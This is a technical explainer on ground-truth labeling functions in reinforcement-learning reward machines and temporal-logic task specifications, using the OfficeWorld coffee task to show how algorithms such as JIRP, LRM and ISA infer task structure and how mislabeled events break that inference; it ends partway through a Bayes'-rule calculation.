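# Ground-Truth Labeling Functions in Reward Machines and Temporal-Logic Task Specifications

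## Reward machines, temporal-logic tasks and the function that labels states

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes those rewards when they depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent fetched coffee before it came to the office. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language that can express the same sort of task as a formula. Both are built from propositions, which are statements such as "the agent is at the office" that are true or false at a given step. Both need a labeling function to determine which propositions are true.

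Researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, r, p, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected value of the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards for the coming steps.

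"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In many ordinary tasks, the reward also depends on earlier steps. Neider (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 1 for visiting places A, B, C and D in that order and −1 for visiting A, C and D. Both routes end with C and then D, so a reward based only on the last step cannot distinguish them. The reward function must take the whole history as its argument, and standard learning algorithms, which require a reward of the form r(s, a, s′), do not apply without modification.

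### Labels and the coffee task

The running example in this literature is OfficeWorld, a grid of rooms. In the version that Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the grid has 12 × 9 cells, the state is the agent's position, and the four actions move the agent up, down, left or right. The vocabulary AP, the finite set of propositions available for describing a task, has eight members: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places A, B, C and D.

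A labeling function is a map

L: S × A × S → 2^AP,

where 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Given a transition, L returns the set of propositions true there, and that set is the label. Moving left from cell (4,6) to the coffee machine at (3,6) gives L((4,6), left, (3,6)) = {coffee}. A move to an unmarked cell gives the empty label { }. Eight propositions allow 2⁸ = 256 labels, but each marked cell in OfficeWorld makes just one proposition true, so only nine ever occur. Applied along a path, L turns a sequence of states into a sequence of labels, the label trace.

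Some authors use a simpler form, L: S → AP, which gives each state exactly one proposition. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, illustrate it with a 4 × 4 grid of four rooms that an agent must patrol in the order A, B, C, D. A path through three cells of room A, one of B and one of C has the label trace A, A, A, B, C. This form loses little in principle, since one can treat each subset of propositions that occurs as a single new symbol. OfficeWorld would then need nine symbols, including one for "nothing here". But the separate symbols for "red circle" and "red triangle" would not show that both objects are red. A function of the state alone also cannot mark an event that depends on a transition, such as "a red object was just picked up", unless the state records it.

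A reward machine takes labels as input. In the formulation of Parac, Nodari and colleagues it is a tuple (U, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, u_A, u_R):

- U is a finite set of internal states, called nodes to keep them apart from states of the environment;
- δᵤ: U × 2^AP → U gives the next node from the current node and the current label;
- δᵣ: U × U → ℝ gives the reward for passing from one node to another;
- u₀ is the initial node, u_A the accepting node (task done) and u_R the rejecting node (task failed for good).

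Toro Icarte and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward machine. In a "simple" reward machine, the reward depends only on the node and the label, so states and actions can affect it only through the labels. In a general one, each node outputs a reward function over S × A × S, so the reward can also depend on details of the state that no proposition describes.

The coffee task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on a decoration. Its machine needs two working nodes, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee". From u₀, a label that contains coffee and not decoration leads to u₁. From u₁, a label that contains office and not decoration leads to u_A and pays 1. A label with decoration leads to u_R from either node, and every other label leaves the node as it is. All other rewards are 0. Parac, Nodari and colleagues trace one short path:

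| Step | Move | Cell | Label | Node afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (4,6) | { } | u₀ | – |
| 1 | left | (3,6) | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4,6) | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4,5) | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4,4) | {office} | u_A | 1 |

The reward comes on the fourth move, so with γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent instead skips the coffee and goes straight down from (4,6), its label trace is { }, { }, {office}, the machine stays in u₀, and the reward is 0. Both paths end with the same transition, from (4,5) down to (4,4).

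Reward machines cannot express some tasks. A machine's only memory is its finite set of nodes, so it can tell histories apart only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. These patterns include sequences, loops, conditions and safety constraints, but not an unlimited count of how often the agent has reached a state.

### The same task as a formula

An LTL formula combines propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of these formulas over infinite label traces σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … A proposition is true at step t if it belongs to σₜ. "Next φ" is true at t if φ is true at t + 1. "φ until ψ" is true at t if ψ is true at t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t until then. "Eventually φ" is short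 for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ".

Leaving decorations aside, the coffee task is

eventually (coffee ∧ next (eventually office)).

On the trace in the table, coffee belongs to σ₁ and office to σ₄, so the formula is true however the trace goes on. The "next" is there because "eventually" includes the present step. Without it, one step at which coffee and office were both true would satisfy the formula, while the machine above would still wait for a later visit to the office. In OfficeWorld the two are in different cells and the distinction is idle. The full task, with decorations, is

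¬decoration until (coffee ∧ ¬decoration ∧ next (¬decoration until (office ∧ ¬decoration))).

A formula is true or false of a whole trajectory and gives no reward along the way. To track progress step by step, researchers use standard algorithms to translate the formula automatically into an automaton. A common choice is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine over the alphabet 2^AP that accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. For the coffee formula, the automaton looks just like the reward machine, with states for waiting for coffee, carrying coffee, done and failed. The "done" state is accepting and loops to itself on every label, so a run that reaches it visits it infinitely often.

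Other formulas need more complex automata. Jackermeier and colleagues draw the automaton for "eventually red, or eventually always green". No finite part of a trace can confirm that green will last, so this automaton includes jumps that consume no label, which the agent uses to commit to one way of satisfying the task. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that deterministic Rabin automata, an older translation target, can grow doubly exponentially in the length of the formula.

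Throughout the translation, the formula, the automaton and the reward machine all take labels from the same alphabet, 2^AP, and have no other access to the environment. Work on LTL tasks therefore needs a labeling function as much as work on reward machines does. *PlatoLTL* (2026), for example, assumes access to such a function in order to define what it means to satisfy a formula in an MDP.

### The product of environment and machine

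In the table the agent is in cell (4,6) twice. The shortest way to finish is to go left the first time and down the second, and no policy of the form π(a | s) can do both reliably, since it has one set of action probabilities per cell. The remedy is to count the node as part of the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a new MDP, the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, u). For a node u at which the task is still running, its transition probabilities are

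p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and its reward, in the notation used above, is r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, u′). The environment moves as before, L labels the move, and the label determines the next node.

Reward in the product depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is Markovian again. Any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so any standard learning algorithm can learn on the pairs. The product has more states, however, since 108 cells and two working nodes make 216 pairs.

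The agent in the product still has access to the full state s. Labels determine when the node changes and what reward the agent receives, but the policy π(a | s, u) can depend on anything in s, including features that no proposition in AP describes. For example, an OfficeWorld agent navigates by its coordinates, even though they are not among the propositions.

### What a labeling function is not

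A labeling function assigns no value to what it labels, so the same function can be used for different tasks. In OfficeWorld, the coffee task, a mail task and a patrol of A, B, C and D all use the same L, and only the machine differs between them. Reward depends on both L and the machine, so L alone does not determine whether reaching a decoration is good, bad or indifferent.

The ground-truth labeling function, L, is also distinct from a sensor or a classifier, whose readings can be wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the two separately. L takes true states and actions and determines the rewards. The agent can consult only an "abstraction model", which takes the history of observations and may be a sensor, a pretrained network or a rule of thumb. In the paper's example, a mining robot gets gold if it digs in the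 rightmost cells of a grid, and L identifies those cells exactly. The robot's abstraction model assigns a 0.6 chance of gold to a cell that holds only iron pyrite. If the robot digs there and takes what it finds to the depot, it earns nothing, regardless of the model's estimate.

Feature maps are more similar to L. A feature map turns a state into a list of numbers for a later computation, and a designer may rescale or mix those numbers freely as long as the computation still works. The outputs of L have to be truth values, because formulas combine them with "not" and "and", and each output has a fixed meaning. Swapping coffee and mail in L without changing the machine therefore changes the task.

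L merges states, since most cells of OfficeWorld have the empty label, but it does not work as a state abstraction, a map that merges states so that an agent can plan over fewer of them. An agent that had only the current label and the node could not tell (4,6) from (4,5) or any other blank cell. L keeps what the reward depends on and discards most of what the agent needs to navigate. This does no harm in the product MDP, because its states still include s.

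### From model checking to camera images

Reinforcement learning took the labeling function from model checking, a technique for verifying hardware and software. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe the technique in their Turing lecture, *Model Checking*. An engineer writes an abstract model of a design and a requirement in temporal logic, and an algorithm determines whether the model satisfies the requirement. If it does not, the algorithm returns a run that violates the requirement. The model is a graph of states, usually defined as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L) of states, actions, transitions, initial states, propositions, and a labeling function L: S → 2^AP (RWTH Aachen course slides, *Transition systems*).

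L is thus part of the model, just as the set of states is. An example in *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) shows why its labels cannot be wrong. Three small programs share a variable x. One adds 1 while x is below 200, one subtracts 1 while x is above 0, and one resets x to 0 when it equals 200. Together they can take x outside the range 0 to 200. Suppose x is 200 and the subtracting program has just checked that x is above 0. If the reset happens before the subtraction, x becomes −1. A state of the model is a list of the variables' values, and the proposition "x lies between 0 and 200" is a comparison on that list. At x = −1 the proposition is false by arithmetic, and nothing has to be detected to establish this.

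The model may still misdescribe the real system, and Baier and Katoen warn that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". They distinguish verification from validation, in which people judge whether the model and the property match what the engineer had in mind. A proposition that fails to capture what the engineer meant is therefore a validation problem, and the verification algorithm cannot detect it.

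In a grid world, the programmer who puts the coffee machine at (3,6) also writes the function that returns {coffee} there. When the agent's input is a camera image, the true state, including the exact angle of every hinge, is unavailable, and someone has to estimate the labels from pixels. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, can do this. They asked the model at which steps of an episode each proposition held and compared the resulting labels with the true ones. The labels were right 99.6% of the time on a plain 8 × 8 grid and 85.7% of the time on rendered scenes of a robot arm, where the model saw only every tenth frame and the researchers interpolated the labels in between. For the proposition "window is fully open", accuracy was 59.0%, lower than the 63.9% a program would have scored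 by always answering "no", since the window was fully open in 36.1% of the frames.

Better models will presumably narrow that gap, but some of the difficulty lies in the images. A cube inside a closed drawer does not appear in any image of the scene, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues had to instruct the model that a cube it could not see was in the drawer. Picking up an object is an event, so detecting it takes at least two frames. Whether a window is "fully open" depends on a cutoff, which is already in a simulator's code but which a person has to choose for a real window. Li and colleagues mention a self-driving car at an intersection, whose task may refer to whether a pedestrian is crossing or what another driver intends. In all these cases a ground-truth labeling function still defines the rewards, but the agent works with a noisy labeling function, an estimate of the true one that can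 be wrong.

### Known machines and unknown ones

Researchers use labeling functions in two different ways. In the older one, a person writes both the reward machine and L, and the agent trains on the resulting task. Knowing the machine speeds up training. After each transition from s to s′, the method that Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experiences considers every node the agent could have been at and computes the next node and the reward that would have followed. An agent that enters the office without coffee then learns something about how to reach the office, which it will need once it has the coffee. One call to L per transition is enough for all the nodes. In the tabular case, which stores one value for each combination of state, node and action, the method converges to an optimal policy.

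In the other use, the machine is unknown and the researcher wants to recover it from data, which may be label traces with the rewards they earned. Neider describes an algorithm that keeps a provisional machine, trains the agent with it, and compares the rewards it predicts with those the agent receives. When a trace contradicts the machine, the algorithm stores the trace and infers a new machine that fits all the stored traces. Many machines will fit, so such methods need a rule for choosing one. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) takes a rule from earlier work on finite-state machines, which is to pick the smallest machine that reproduces the observed rewards.

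A reward machine can also be learned from behavior alone. Shehab and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, assume that an observer knows an agent's optimal policy, as a function of the state and the label trace so far, but sees neither rewards nor nodes. If the agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two label traces, those traces must have led to different nodes, because the policy depends only on the state and the node. At (4,6) in OfficeWorld, an agent on the coffee task favors left after the trace { } and down after { }, {coffee}, { }, so the machine has at least two nodes and these traces end in different ones. Each such pair becomes a logical constraint, and a solver searches for the smallest machine that satisfies them all.

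When an agent is being trained, L runs a reward machine that has already been written. In inference, L produces the data from which the machine is inferred, so labeling errors can lead to errors in the inferred task. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) survey methods for learning reward machines and call their reliance on a predefined labeling function a critical bottleneck. They point out that even the work that allows for uncertain labels assumes that a noisy labeling function exists.

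## Why inference methods take the labeling function as given and exact

Calling a labeling function "given and exact" can mean assuming four separate things about it:

- The vocabulary is sufficient: histories with the same label trace always receive the same rewards.
- The labels are available: whoever runs the inference can find out what L returns for the states in the data.
- The labels are correct: the values that reach the inference method are those of the ground-truth labeling function.
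- The agent acts on the same distinctions: its behavior depends on the past only through the node that the labels lead to. This matters when the data are an agent's behavior and the aim is to find its goal.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. The coffee task, with decorations left aside, is enough to show it.

The vocabulary becomes insufficient if coffee is removed and the other seven propositions are kept. An agent that starts at (4,6), goes left to the coffee machine, comes back and goes down twice to the office gets a reward of 1. An agent that starts at the same place and goes down, up, down and down gets 0. Both have the label trace { }, { }, { }, { }, {office}. The labels are still available and correct. The agent may even act on the same distinctions that the labels make, if its memory uses those seven propositions and it treats the two histories alike.

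A simulator may compute every label correctly and pass it to the agent, while the researcher's log holds only coordinates and rewards, with no map of what each cell contains. The labels are then exact but unavailable to the researcher who needs them.

Suppose instead that the researcher gets labels from a camera that misses the coffee machine on one trip. That trip then appears in the log as { }, { }, { }, { }, {office} with a final reward of 1. The reduced vocabulary produced the same record, so the researcher cannot tell from the log alone whether a detector failed or the vocabulary lacks a proposition.

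Finally, suppose the vocabulary is sufficient and the labels are available and correct, but the agent remembers only whether it has entered column 3, where the coffee machine is. In training it went there only for coffee, so it earned full reward. If it later strays into a blank cell of column 3, it heads for the office without coffee. Its behavior then doesn't follow the reward machine, even though the rewards still do.

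Shehab and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on learning from an observed policy, state this last condition as an equation. If σ is the label trace so far, then

π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(u₀, σ)),

where δᵤ* applies δᵤ to the labels of σ one after another. The left side is what the observer knows, and the right side is how the agent is supposed to choose. The agent that remembers column 3 breaks the equation, since it can be in the same cell after the same label trace and act differently. Methods that learn from rewards can do without the equation, because the rewards come from the environment whatever the agent has in mind.

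### Sufficient labels and finite memory

Write λ(h) for the label trace of a history h, and ρ(h) for the sequence of rewards along it. A vocabulary with its labeling function is sufficient if, for all histories h and h′ that can occur,

λ(h) = λ(h′) implies ρ(h) = ρ(h′).

Some papers make a slightly weaker assumption. Parac and colleagues require only that the label trace and the current state together determine the reward. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the label trace determines whether the episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal. In every version, whether the labels are sufficient depends on the task. For example, dropping "mail" doesn't affect the coffee task but makes a mail task impossible to express.

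A large enough vocabulary is always sufficient, because if every transition has its own proposition, the label trace repeats the history. *Learning Reward Machines* uses a similar vocabulary, with one proposition for every pair of action and observation, to prove that a suitable machine exists in certain partially observable environments. Vocabularies like these are useless as summaries, because different histories never produce the same label trace.

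Even a sufficient vocabulary does not guarantee a finite machine. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at the office if it has visited A and B equally often. The labels for A, B and the office determine every reward. But two label traces can lead to the same node only if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. After n visits to A and none to B, the agent needs n visits to B before it can earn the reward at the office, so the traces with 0, 1, 2, 3, … visits to A all need different nodes. A finite machine exists exactly when the label traces fall into finitely many groups, where traces in the same group earn the same rewards under every continuation. If every episode has at most T steps, the counts are bounded and a finite machine exists, though its size grows with T.

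### Joint inference of a machine and a policy

The algorithm that keeps a provisional machine and revises it when the rewards contradict it comes from Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. They call it JIRP. It uses labels at every stage:

1. JIRP starts with some hypothesis machine H, one table of action values for each node of H, and an empty sample X.
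2. The agent runs an episode. After each transition, L gives the label and the label gives the next node of H. The agent also updates the tables of the other nodes from the same transition. The episode returns a label trace λ and a reward sequence ρ.
3. JIRP runs H on λ. If the output differs from ρ, the pair (λ, ρ) is a counterexample, and JIRP adds it to X.
4. JIRP searches for the smallest machine that reproduces every pair in X. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, it writes a formula of propositional logic that has a solution exactly when some machine with k nodes fits the sample. A SAT solver, a program that looks for solutions to such formulas, tries each one, and the first solution found spells out the new machine.
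5. JIRP resets the action values and returns to step 2 with the new hypothesis.

In the coffee task, for example, suppose the first hypothesis has one node and always outputs 0. Xu and colleagues label only transitions, so a trace begins with the first move. The agent happens to pass the coffee machine and then the office, which gives the labels {coffee}, { }, { }, {office} and the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. The smallest machine that fits this trace still has one node, but it outputs 1 at the office regardless of what came before. Trained on that machine, the agent goes straight to the office and receives rewards 0, 0 for the labels { }, {office}. No one-node machine fits both traces, because it would have to output 1 for {office} in the first and 0 in the second.

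Two nodes are enough because the episode ends at the office, but more than one two-node reward machine fits the data. The solver may return the intended one, in which {coffee} leads to the node that gives the reward. It may also return one that ignores coffee and gives the reward after an even number of blank steps, since the rewarded trace has two blank steps and the unrewarded trace has one. A trip that passes the coffee machine twice rules out the second reward machine, because its labels, {coffee}, { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, include three blank steps and the trip still earns 1.

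Xu and colleagues prove that this process almost surely ends with a machine that matches the true one on every label trace the environment can produce, and that the policy converges to an optimal one. The core of the proof is short:

- X only grows, so the smallest machine that fits it never gets smaller.
- Each new machine fits all the stored counterexamples, and each earlier machine failed on one of them, so no machine comes back.
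- The true machine fits everything in X, so the smallest machine that fits never has more nodes than the true one.
- There are only finitely many machines up to that size, so the revisions stop.

If the final machine still differed from the true one, the two would differ on some trace of bounded length. An agent that keeps exploring would eventually produce that trace and force another revision, so the machine would not be final. The bound is 2^(|S|+1) · (n + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and n the number of nodes in the true machine. For the 108 cells of the 9 × 12 OfficeWorld grid and a machine of two or three nodes, this exceeds 10³³ steps. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their experiments on that grid.

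### The effect of one wrong label

If a detector misses the coffee machine on one rewarded trip, JIRP receives the labels { }, { }, { }, {office} with the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. Each stage of the algorithm then goes wrong in a different way, even if the current hypothesis is already the true machine.

| Stage | Effect of the missed label |
|---|---|
| Tracking the node during the episode | H stays at "no coffee yet" while the agent has coffee. The agent chooses actions from the wrong table and updates values with the wrong next node. |
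| Comparing rewards | The true machine predicts 0 at the office and the agent receives 1, so JIRP rejects the true machine. |
| Searching for the smallest machine | The solver has to fit the bad trace, for example by counting blank steps. |
| Convergence | The true machine no longer fits everything in X, so its size no longer limits the size of the hypotheses. |

JIRP never removes a counterexample, so the mislabeled trace stays in the sample permanently. If the agent later goes down, up, down and down, it produces the same labels but earns nothing. The new hypothesis fits the mislabeled trace, so it predicts a reward for this trip too, and JIRP stores the trip as another counterexample. The sample now contains one label trace with two different reward sequences. No machine of any size can reproduce both, so the search over k = 1, 2, 3, … never ends. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and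 Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) makes the general point that, under mistaken labels, there may be no reward machine that fits the observed rewards.

Some errors in detecting events are harmless, although Parac and colleagues write that any such errors lead to incorrect machines. If the detector wrongly reports mail at a blank cell, the true reward machine for the coffee task does not react to it and still outputs the right rewards. The proof requires only that the true machine reproduces the recorded rewards when run on the recorded labels, so it still holds when the errors are in propositions that the task ignores. But while the machine is unknown, nobody knows which propositions those are.

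### Other ways to infer a machine or a formula

JIRP searches for the smallest machine that explains the rewards. The optimization method in *Learning Reward Machines* (LRM) has a different objective because its agent does not see the full state and needs the machine as a memory. In one test environment, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the blue room or the green room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine with one node that gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie explains all the rewards but does not record where the cookie is.

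LRM therefore looks for nodes that help to predict the next label. For a node u and a label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that ever came next in the data. Among machines up to a set size, LRM picks the one that minimizes

Σ log |N(uₜ, σₜ)|,

summed over all steps of all traces. A node that records "the cookie is in the blue room" removes the possibility of finding it in the green room, so it makes some of these sets smaller. Rewards come in only at the end, as averages for each node and label.

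In LRM, L supplies both the machine's input and the labels it has to predict. Unlike in JIRP, a wrong label cannot make the problem unsolvable, but it adds an impossible event to some N(u, σ) and makes a good machine score worse. It can also cause needless work, because LRM considers a new machine whenever it encounters a label that the current sets exclude. LRM requires detectors for the propositions as an input, and the paper's result that the optimization favors the right machine in the limit is relative to the L it receives.

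Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use logic programming instead. Their method, ISA, sorts traces by whether they reached the goal, ended in failure, or did neither. It turns each trace into logical facts, such as "coffee was observed at step 1". A program called ILASP then searches for an automaton that accepts every goal trace, rejects every failed trace, and leaves the rest undecided. ISA repeats the search when the agent produces a trace that the current automaton misclassifies, and it keeps the automaton to as few nodes as possible.

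ISA's transitions are conditioned on formulas such as "coffee and not office", so a learned automaton shows which propositions matter at each point. The learner receives only the facts that L produced, not coordinates or images. As in JIRP, one missed coffee label can make a goal trace identical to an unfinished one, and then no automaton fits both. Parac and colleagues' later method for noisy labels builds on ISA and lets the learner leave some traces unexplained, with a penalty.

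Other methods learn from queries. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite-state machine from two kinds. A membership query requests the machine's output on a chosen input sequence. A conjecture query proposes a whole machine and returns either "correct" or a counterexample. Shehab and colleagues point out that reward-machine learners based on L* need an oracle that can answer both. *Learning Reward Machines* lists versions that get the answers from a known model of the environment, from expert demonstrations, or from the agent's own exploration.

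An exploring agent answers a membership query by acting in the environment until it produces the requested label trace, then observing the reward. Some queries have no answer because the trace is impossible. In OfficeWorld, for example, {office} cannot immediately follow {coffee} because the two cells are not adjacent. The agent also relies on L to know when it has produced the right trace, so if a label is wrong, it records the reward for a sequence that did not occur.

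Researchers who infer LTL formulas from demonstrations start from label traces too. Neider and Gavran, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Seshia and colleagues, and Kasenberg and Scheutz all search for formulas over propositions chosen beforehand. The demonstrations may satisfy the unknown formula, violate it, or be a mix of both. A trip to the coffee machine and then the office satisfies "eventually office" as well as the full coffee formula. A failed trip straight to the office rules out "eventually office", but many other formulas remain. Shehab and colleagues call the problem inherently ill-posed for this reason, and note that researchers narrow it with templates or restricted classes of formulas. These restrictions don't protect against wrong labels. If the detector misses the coffee on a successful trip, the correct formula is false on a demonstration that is supposed to satisfy it.

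### The reasons for the assumption

Researchers who assumed that the labeling function is given and exact did not think this was realistic. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote of the methods for learning reward machines that "all these methods assume access to a correct labelling function". They called perfect event detectors unrealistic in many real-world problems and said it was unclear what the next node should be if a detector fails with some known probability. *Learning Reward Machines* names noisy detectors as an open problem and says that choosing suitable detectors may be an obstacle to using the method at all. Researchers kept making the assumption for several reasons, some better than others.

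One reason is habit. Reinforcement learning inherited L from verification, where its labels are right by definition. Later work then removed other assumptions one at a time. The learning method that JIRP builds on is given the reward machine but not the transition probabilities. JIRP no longer assumes a known reward machine, but it still takes L as given. It is odd to assume that an action's outcome can't be predicted but that the propositions true afterward can always be identified.

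Taking the labeling function as given and exact can be defended when a person designs the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that someone has to program the rewards, so the agent may as well be given access to the program. Whoever writes a reward for bringing coffee to the office has to write code that detects coffee and offices. This argument works when the reward machine is known, but it applies much less to inference, where the person looking for the machine may not have written the rewards and may have no access to the code.

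Labels also make the search much smaller. With two working nodes and the nine labels that occur in OfficeWorld, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of transitions between the working nodes. If the machine read the 108 cells directly, there would be 2²¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁵. If the labels were unknown, finding them would add a search over 9¹⁰⁸, or about 10¹⁰³, ways to assign nine labels to the cells. The difference in scale remains even though solvers do not try these possibilities one by one and many of the assignments are identical up to renaming.

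Labels also make it possible to shorten the data by removing consecutive repetitions of the same label. In *Learning Reward Machines*, this reduced a million steps of traces from the cookie environment to about 49,000, which the paper's local search processed in under two and a half minutes on a large multi-core machine. Removing repetitions is safe only under the further assumption that the task does not depend on how long a label lasts.

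This is a strong practical reason, but it conflicts with sufficiency. Someone who is unsure which propositions a task depends on should include more of them, and each extra proposition can double the number of possible labels. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how the number of observable events changes the learner's performance. In LRM, the time local search takes to examine the alternatives to a machine also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Keeping the search space small therefore depends partly on guessing the right propositions in advance.

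Convergence proofs only partly explain why inference methods assume correct labels. JIRP's theorem assumes that some reward machine encodes the rewards in terms of the labels, which requires a sufficient vocabulary and correct labels. Without them, the argument that limits the size of the hypotheses fails. But the experiments of Xu and colleagues did not rely on the theorem, because their episodes were far shorter than it requires and they replaced the exact SAT search with a faster heuristic that the guarantee does not cover. The heuristic builds a tree of all the stored traces and merges nodes as long as the result still fits the traces. Xu and colleagues report that the policies usually converged anyway. The heuristic still needs consistent labels, as the exact search does, because a tree cannot give two different rewards to the same label trace.

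In the benchmarks, correct labels could be computed directly from the simulator's state and the agent's action. In Xu and colleagues' driving task, a car has to stop at intersections on ordinary roads and keep going on priority roads. The label for stopping is true when the action is "stay" and the car's position is on a list of intersections. The label for a priority road reads a simulator variable, and the label for the destination compares coordinates. Xu and colleagues state that, for simplicity, they assume the car correctly senses whether it is on a priority road. JIRP learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two other methods still received almost no reward after two million.

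One of those two methods received a record of which labels had occurred, and the other used the labels as subtasks. The neural-network baselines in *Learning Reward Machines* also received the output of the labeling function. This is a fair way to measure what a machine adds once labels exist. It gives no idea of what the labels cost to obtain, or of how much of the advantage would survive without them. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, observe that most standard environments do not output labels, so a user has to write a labeling function before any of these methods will run. That function has to be general enough to serve many tasks and specific enough for the one at hand. The successes come mainly from environments in which someone had already done this work.

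The best argument for the assumption is that it separates perception from task structure. "Fetch coffee, then go to the office" is the same task in any building, and only the labeling function has to change. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learn automata from labels because they want a description of subgoals that does not depend on the state space. The separation also lets researchers work on detectors and inference separately, and it keeps the learned machine readable.

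Treating labeling and inference separately is justified only if each can be checked without the other, and the coffee example shows that this is not always possible. When a log contains one label trace with two different rewards, either the perception is wrong or the vocabulary is too small, and the log is not enough to tell which. Separation can also discard useful information even when every label is correct. *Learning Reward Machines* gives an example in which an invisible force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up, and pressing a button switches the force off. The only propositions are "button pressed" and "cookie eaten". Pressing the button changes how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, but not which labels can follow which. A two-node machine would capture this perfectly, but LRM may fail to find it because the evidence is in movements that the labels don't record.

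### How much of the assumption remains in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods relax parts of the assumption. The table compares four of them.

| Method | Sufficient vocabulary | Available labels | Correct labels | Agent acts on the machine's nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues, 2025 | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Parac and colleagues, 2026 | Assumed | Estimates from sensors | Not assumed | Not needed |
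| Krug and Neider, 2026 | Replaced by conditions on states, which must suffice | Not needed | Not needed, but states must be accurate | Not needed |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2026 | Some labeling with the chosen number of symbols must suffice | Not needed | Not needed | Assumed |

Parac and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most methods for learning reward machines still assume a perfect labeling function. Their method works with probabilities that the agent computes from sensor readings. The true labels must still carry enough information to determine rewards and when the episode ends, but the agent doesn't have to receive those labels without error.

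Krug and Neider remove the labeling function by using symbolic reward machines, in which each transition has a guard, a formula about the raw state. For example, a transition that would require the label {coffee} in an ordinary reward machine can instead require that x = 3 and y = 6. Their learning algorithm follows the same loop as JIRP but uses trajectories of raw states instead of label traces. The user lists the possible guards in one version of the algorithm and supplies templates for them in the other.

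This makes the method usable in standard environments, but it still assumes a suitable vocabulary, now in the form of a list of guards. If no guard on the list can pick out the coffee machine, the learner cannot express the task. The guards in the paper are statements of linear arithmetic, which suit coordinates and speeds. They would be a poor fit for camera images, because no short linear formula over pixel values describes a coffee machine. Krug and Neider also note that a recent extension, first-order reward machines, still needs a labeling function, as do most related approaches. In that extension, a user who wants to refer to a range of values has to fix the range in advance.

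The 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues goes furthest. It sets up a single SAT problem whose unknowns include both the reward machine and the labeling function, which Toro Icarte and colleagues had said nobody knew how to learn at the same time. One group of variables records which node follows which under each symbol, and another records which symbol each state receives. With nine symbols and 108 states, the second group would add 972 yes-or-no variables to the 36 that describe a machine with two nodes. The data are pairs of state trajectories that must end in different nodes, and a further constraint can encode prior knowledge about the machine.

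Such a search produces symbols without names. The solver may put the coffee machine's cell in its own class, but the solution doesn't identify that class as "coffee". The method also still assumes that the agent bases its actions on the reward machine's nodes. For the agent that remembers column 3, the search could find a labeling that marks the column and describe the agent's behavior correctly, which the 2025 method could not do because it used the designer's fixed labels.

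## What happens when the labels are sometimes wrong

When a sensor reports coffee, the chance that coffee is really there can be much lower than the accuracy of the sensor suggests. Parac and colleagues work this out for a coffee sensor in OfficeWorld. Its sensitivity, the probability that it fires when coffee is present, is 99%. Its specificity, the probability that it stays silent when coffee is absent, is also 99%. Two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, so the probability of coffee before any reading is 2/108. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee once the sensor has fired is

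0.99 · (2/108) / [0.99 · (2/108) + 0.01 · (106/108)] ≈ 0.65.

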